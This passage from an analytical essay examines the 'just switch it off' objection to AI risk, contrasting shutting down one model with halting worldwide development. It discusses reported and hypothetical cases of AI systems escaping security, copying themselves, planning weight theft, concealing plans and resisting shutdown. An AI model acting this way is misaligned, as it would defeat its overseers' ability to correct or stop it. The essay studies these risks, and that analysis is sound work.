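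As an invented example, suppose that complete success benefits each country by 3 units and taking part sets it back by 1. If every other country has eliminated polio, the last one gains 2 by doing the same and nothing by refusing. In an AI halt, the last country would also gain 2 by joining, but it might gain 5 by refusing, minus whatever harm it expects its own AI to do to it. It would do better to join only if it expected that harm to be greater than 3, or if the other countries could penalize refusal heavily enough.

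## Which level the "just switch it off" objection assumes

People who answer warnings about AI with "just switch it off" usually picture a company withdrawing its own model, which it can do in an evening. But the warnings are often about AI development as a whole, and a single country could undermine a worldwide halt by continuing to develop AI.

### From Turing's power switch to the Roomba

The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned switching machines off in a 1951 BBC radio talk. He supposed that machines might one day think better than people do. Even if people could keep the machines under control, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought they should "feel greatly humbled" as a species. He spoke of machines and moments in the plural, so he seems to have imagined people using the switch more than once.

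Later, people used the same idea to dismiss the danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) that "We can always just switch it off" was perhaps the most common response among AI researchers. He didn't name any of the researchers, so it's hard to tell what they meant by "it".

Named people who have said something similar in public have usually been talking about a single product. Helen Greiner co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, she said that robots would not hurt people, because owners would scrap or return a harmful robot, or somebody would sue. The worst accident her company had imagined for the Roomba was that it might drag embers out of a fireplace and burn the house down, which she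 said had never happened.

At the museum's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted that by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant, such as one that does a physicist's thinking overnight. He added that "you can turn it off if you don't like it". President Trump's "little gear" was likewise for stopping one robot.

These statements may well be true of the products in question. But Schmidt, at least, didn't conclude from his assistant's off button that AI in general was safe. Earlier that evening he had discussed recursive self-improvement, which he described as the point where a system begins to learn on its own. He said of this larger danger that "we have to decide what we're going to allow it to do", and by "we" he meant humanity, not just the owner of an assistant.

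### The argument written out

People who make the objection seldom set it out step by step. It would go roughly like this:

1. A dangerous AI is one identifiable system.
2. Someone in charge of that system can switch it off in time.
3. Therefore, AI poses no lasting catastrophic risk.

The objection's premises are about one model under one operator, but its conclusion is about every model anyone will ever build. The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premises were true of each model, because an operator who can switch a model off may not do it, just as some drivers run red lights even though they can brake. A defender would have to add that the people in charge of every dangerous model, in every company and country, will use the switch in time.

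Most products don't need such a strong guarantee. If a manufacturer recalls 19 of 20 faulty vacuum cleaners, the last one may burn down a house. That would be terrible for the people who live there, but the manufacturer could still recall the next faulty machine. The gap in the argument matters only if a single missed model could do damage that people can't recover from. Someone who thinks no model could ever do that much damage should argue for that directly, because if they are right, AI would be safe from catastrophe even without an off switch.

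Greiner's version does offer a way to get from one machine to a whole industry. Manufacturers know that customers will return a dangerous robot and that courts may make them pay for the harm, so they have a reason to make all their robots safe. This probably works well for vacuum cleaners, but less well if the harm is hard to trace to one company or too large for the company to ever pay for. Lawsuits also come after the damage, which is too late if the damage is a catastrophe.

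### Switching off one model once

"We can switch it off" is often true today when "it" means one model. Claude Fable 5 went offline within five hours of the government's letter, and OpenAI says it can stop an internal research job within 35 seconds. The claim is much less true of a model whose weights are public or stolen.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine a far more difficult shutdown that also succeeds. Their scenario is set in the late 2020s, when AI does a significant part of AI research and the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a national project. One frontier system breaks out of its security, copies itself to many rented servers and attacks critical infrastructure, killing hundreds of people. Governments then shut down and delete every copy.

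The rogue system is gone, but governments take the attack as an early sign of much larger problems, because the path of AI development that led to it hasn't changed. Ideally, the United States and China would stop developing AI altogether, but each fears that the other would race ahead. They instead agree on measures such as limits on the size of new training runs, with checks that both sides comply.

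Scher and Thiergart present this as a plausible story, not necessarily the one they most expect, and they give no evidence of how likely such an attack is. It is still a useful test of the argument, because people identify the dangerous system and switch it off, yet AI remains dangerous. The shutdown comes too late for hundreds of people, though a defender of the argument could fairly say that it comes in time to prevent a lasting catastrophe.

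Governments have reacted similarly to a single failure before. In 1986 an explosion destroyed one reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant. The plant's other reactors returned to service, and the last ran until 2000. Italy, which had nothing to do with the accident, had abandoned nuclear power by 1990. According to Russell, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year from 1991 to 2010 as in the years just before Chernobyl. Italians may have overestimated the danger of their own plants, but they saw that losing one bad reactor didn't settle what to do about the others.

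### Switching off every dangerous model

A more ambitious defender could say that people will switch off each dangerous model as it appears. This claim does cover AI as a whole, but people would have to succeed every time. If they have a probability *p* of catching each model in time, and the outcomes are independent, then:

chance of catching all *n* models = *p*ⁿ

Suppose that 20 dangerous models appear over the years. If people have a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that they catch all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If they have a 99% chance of catching each one, the chance of catching all 20 is about 82%. To have a 95% chance of catching all 20, they could miss only about one model in 390.

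Even 95% may be optimistic, because somebody has to notice the problem, decide to act and then carry out the shutdown. If each step works 95% of the time, the whole shutdown works about 86% of the time, and the chance of stopping all 20 models falls to about 5%. The second step, deciding to act, failed in OpenAI's September 2026 incident, when a training run continued for more than two hours after monitoring had flagged it.

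The calculation overstates the risk in one way, because missing a dangerous model doesn't always lead to catastrophe. Several companies' models broke into outside systems in 2026 before anyone stopped them, and no catastrophe followed. If a missed model has a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, and each model has a 95% chance of being caught, the chance of getting through all 20 without a catastrophe is (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)²⁰, or about 90%. This is much better than 36%, but still leaves nearly a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

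The assumption of independence also matters. If all the misses came from one blind spot that every developer shared, people would have a 95% chance of catching all 20 models and a 5% chance of missing every one. A perfect record would be much more likely than in the independent case, but a failure would be much worse.

### Whether each shutdown improves the next

A defender can also reply that people learn. Early incidents show engineers what to look for, and each shutdown gives them practice for the next. Learning can change the result a great deal, as these invented cases show:

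| Chance of missing each dangerous model | Chance of catching all 20 |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 36% |
| Stays at 1% | 82% |
| Starts at 5% and falls by a fifth after each model | 78% |
| Starts at 5% and halves after each model | 90% |
| Starts at 5% and rises by a tenth after each model | 4% |

If the chance of a miss keeps halving, people would have about a 90% chance of catching every model whether there were 20 or 2,000, because nearly all the risk comes from the first few. The last row shows what happens if models become harder to catch faster than people get better at catching them. In that case, the chance of missing the twentieth model rises to 31%.

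Some evidence suggests that developers learn. OpenAI improved its monitoring after the July break-in at Hugging Face and became better at noticing trouble. But it hadn't yet learned how to keep a model in training off the internet, and another of its models got online in September.

Companies also won't learn much from warnings if they always explain them away. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute write that companies repeatedly observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, and each time found a reason to dismiss the incident, such as that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Some of these reasons may have been correct, since a model may behave differently outside an artificial test. Companies did respond more seriously with the pauses of 2026, after their models had broken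 into real systems.

People may also draw the wrong lessons from the incidents they notice. A clumsy model reveals itself early, so engineers can study what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI smarter than people to hide its plans until it is too late to respond. If they're right, experience with clumsy models could make developers more confident without making them much better at catching the models that matter most. The defender would answer that ability tends to grow gradually, so some model should try to deceive its developer and fail before another succeeds. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the developer recognising the failed attempt as deception.

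More capable models could also make shutdowns harder. Scher and Thiergart cite a security study in which the most serious category of attack involves roughly 1,000 people working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Few organisations can carry out such an attack today. Once AI reaches the level of human experts, they write, a top-priority state operation might use something more like 100,000 AIs. Defenders could use AI too, but some protections are built into hardware, so a fix might take years to reach every chip.

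The blogger Roko argues in *Why can’t you just turn it off?* (2023) that people may not take the threat seriously enough early on to switch anything off, and that by the time they do, the AI may be too powerful to stop. One commenter on the post thought people would be readier to use the switch if a similar AI had already committed mass murder. That is probably true, since a disaster would teach people more quickly than a near miss, but many people would already have died.

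So the defender needs incidents serious enough to change people's behaviour but small enough to survive. The break-ins of 2026 may have been like this, since they led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some of their training and seem to have done limited damage. This supports the defender's case, but it would be rash to count on learning every important lesson with so little damage.

### Stopping development

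Some people who say "we can switch it off" mean that we can stop developing AI if it becomes too dangerous. Unlike switching off existing models, this would deal with models that nobody has built yet. But these people already accept that AI could become dangerous enough to stop, so they don't disagree with the warning. Because they are proposing a policy, they need to say who would stop, how others would check, and what would happen to a country that refused.

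Schmidt came close to this position at the 2026 debate. He expects AI to bring enormous benefits and thinks people could contain a superintelligence. But if human values don't shape the technology, he said, "we should stop and regulate it". Soares, who was on the same panel, wants governments to sign a treaty against racing to build AI smarter than humans. He would leave self-driving cars and AI for drug discovery alone, and he thinks such a treaty would be easier to achieve than nuclear arms control. They disagree sharply about how likely a disaster is, but both would stop development under some conditions.

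The moderator, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, ended the evening by calling for a treaty against building the most dangerous kind of AI. He compared the situation to the Cold War, when fear of mutual destruction led governments to negotiate, and he expects people to negotiate again as the dangers of AI become more real.

Nuclear arms control gives reason to hope that rivals can negotiate over AI, but it is a poor guide to how long they can wait. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when they already had thousands of nuclear warheads and an agreement could still be useful. Governments that wait to halt AI may be too late, because no treaty could take back published weights or training methods.

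Anyone counting on a future halt therefore has a reason to support preparations for it now, such as tracking AI chips. It would be inconsistent to reassure people that governments can always stop AI development while opposing the measures that would make this possible.

### Would the switch work, and who would use it?

Most of the published replies question whether people could switch off even one model. Russell expects that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of the off switch and taken steps against it. It would do so because being switched off would stop it from achieving whatever objective people had given it, so it wouldn't need any wish to live. He compares switching it off to beating AlphaGo, the program that defeated the world's best Go players, by "just" putting the stones on the right squares. That is easy to describe but hard to do, because the program is much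 better at the game than you are.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI whom Russell quotes, thinks AIs won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that they don't need one, because staying switched on helps with almost any objective. That seems right, but a machine with a reason to avoid being switched off would also need the ability to prevent it, and training might have taught the machine to accept shutdown anyway. Russell thinks the solution is to stop building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

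If Russell is right, people might be unable to switch off even one superintelligent machine, and the objection fails at the first level. Even if he is wrong and they could switch it off, they would still have to deal with every other dangerous model. The gap between stopping one model and stopping AI as a whole therefore doesn't depend on any machine resisting, because somebody might leave a dangerous model running even if every model were easy to switch off.

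Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a company would want to switch off its models, because models bring in revenue. The events of 2026 support them to some extent. When OpenAI and Anthropic chose to pause parts of their work, they kept their existing products available to customers. Fable's customers lost access because of a government order. Companies have withdrawn models voluntarily at other times, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay, but Tay was an experiment that earned no money.

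Yudkowsky and Soares also say that an AI might escape before its operators noticed. It could persuade a rogue state to shelter it in a data centre, or run smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. They don't estimate how likely this is, and it would require an AI much better at hacking and concealment than one that merely misbehaves in a test. But if an AI did escape, the developer's own off switch would no longer stop it.

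In *Can't we just unplug it?*, Sourbut asks who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug something, questions that apply at every level. For a model that only its developer runs, "we" could be a few engineers and their manager. For a worldwide halt, it would have to include governments that distrust one another. The claim "we can unplug it" can therefore be true of one company's model without being true of worldwide development.

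Sourbut admits that he doesn't develop this question far, but he points out that people have trouble acting together even on climate change, where the danger is relatively clear. The more ambiguous a danger is, he says, the harder it is to agree on what to give up. He also suggests that people readily picture a single machine because they tend to think of AI as a simple program running on a laptop, when modern software is often spread across a large network.

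His main advice is to avoid building systems that are hard to unplug. Developers would have to follow this advice before there is anything to switch off, when they decide what to train and how to connect it to the rest of the world. One careful company could do this with its own models, but it couldn't make its rivals do the same.

### When "off switch" means something larger

People can also make the opposite mistake and answer a claim about one model with a claim about AI as a whole. Suppose someone says a company should withdraw a model because it is helping criminals hack hospitals, and a critic replies that nobody can stop progress. The critic may be right, but the company can still withdraw the model, and the hospitals would be safer if the criminals had no equally good replacement.

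Tyson has said the "genie is out of the bottle", according to Fox News' *Astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson warns AI could be 'nail in the coffin'*. He was talking about AI's effects on society in general, including on jobs, so the phrase at least fitted his subject.

A critic can strengthen this reply by showing that other models would do the same harm. Anthropic did so during the Fable dispute, when it reported that less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. People can test this claim. If it's true, withdrawing one model does little to reduce that particular danger, even though the withdrawal is possible.

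In Roko's post, written in November 2023 just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, "turn it off" refers to a company's AI development rather than a single model. He described the dismissal as an attempt to turn off OpenAI's rapid push towards AI smarter than humans. When the staff rebelled, he concluded that the AI had won. In his view, people can't just turn AI off because they won't want to.

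A commenter objected that people who talk about turning off a dangerous AI usually mean the AI itself, whereas Roko was talking about turning off the company. The objection is fair, because Altman's dismissal is weak evidence about whether OpenAI would switch off a model that was doing visible harm. The dismissal didn't switch off any model, and a later review found that safety wasn't the reason for it. Employees who would fight to save their company might also readily agree to withdraw one bad product.

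Roko has a point that people may refuse to use a switch that works, but their reasons differ by level. An AI company's staff might resist ending its training program because they would lose their jobs and shares. A government might resist a worldwide halt because it fears a rival's army. Persuading one wouldn't necessarily help persuade the other.

Malo Bourgon had to address this ambiguity when he spoke to Canadian members of parliament. "Branding is hard," he said, according to openparliament.ca, before explaining that building an off-switch wouldn't mean shutting down all AI development. Depending on whether they had in mind a single machine or AI as a whole, listeners could have thought he wanted to put a button in a data centre or take away everyone's chatbot. Bourgon meant the ability to limit the most powerful systems, and he told the MPs that neither this ability nor the political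 will to use it exists yet.
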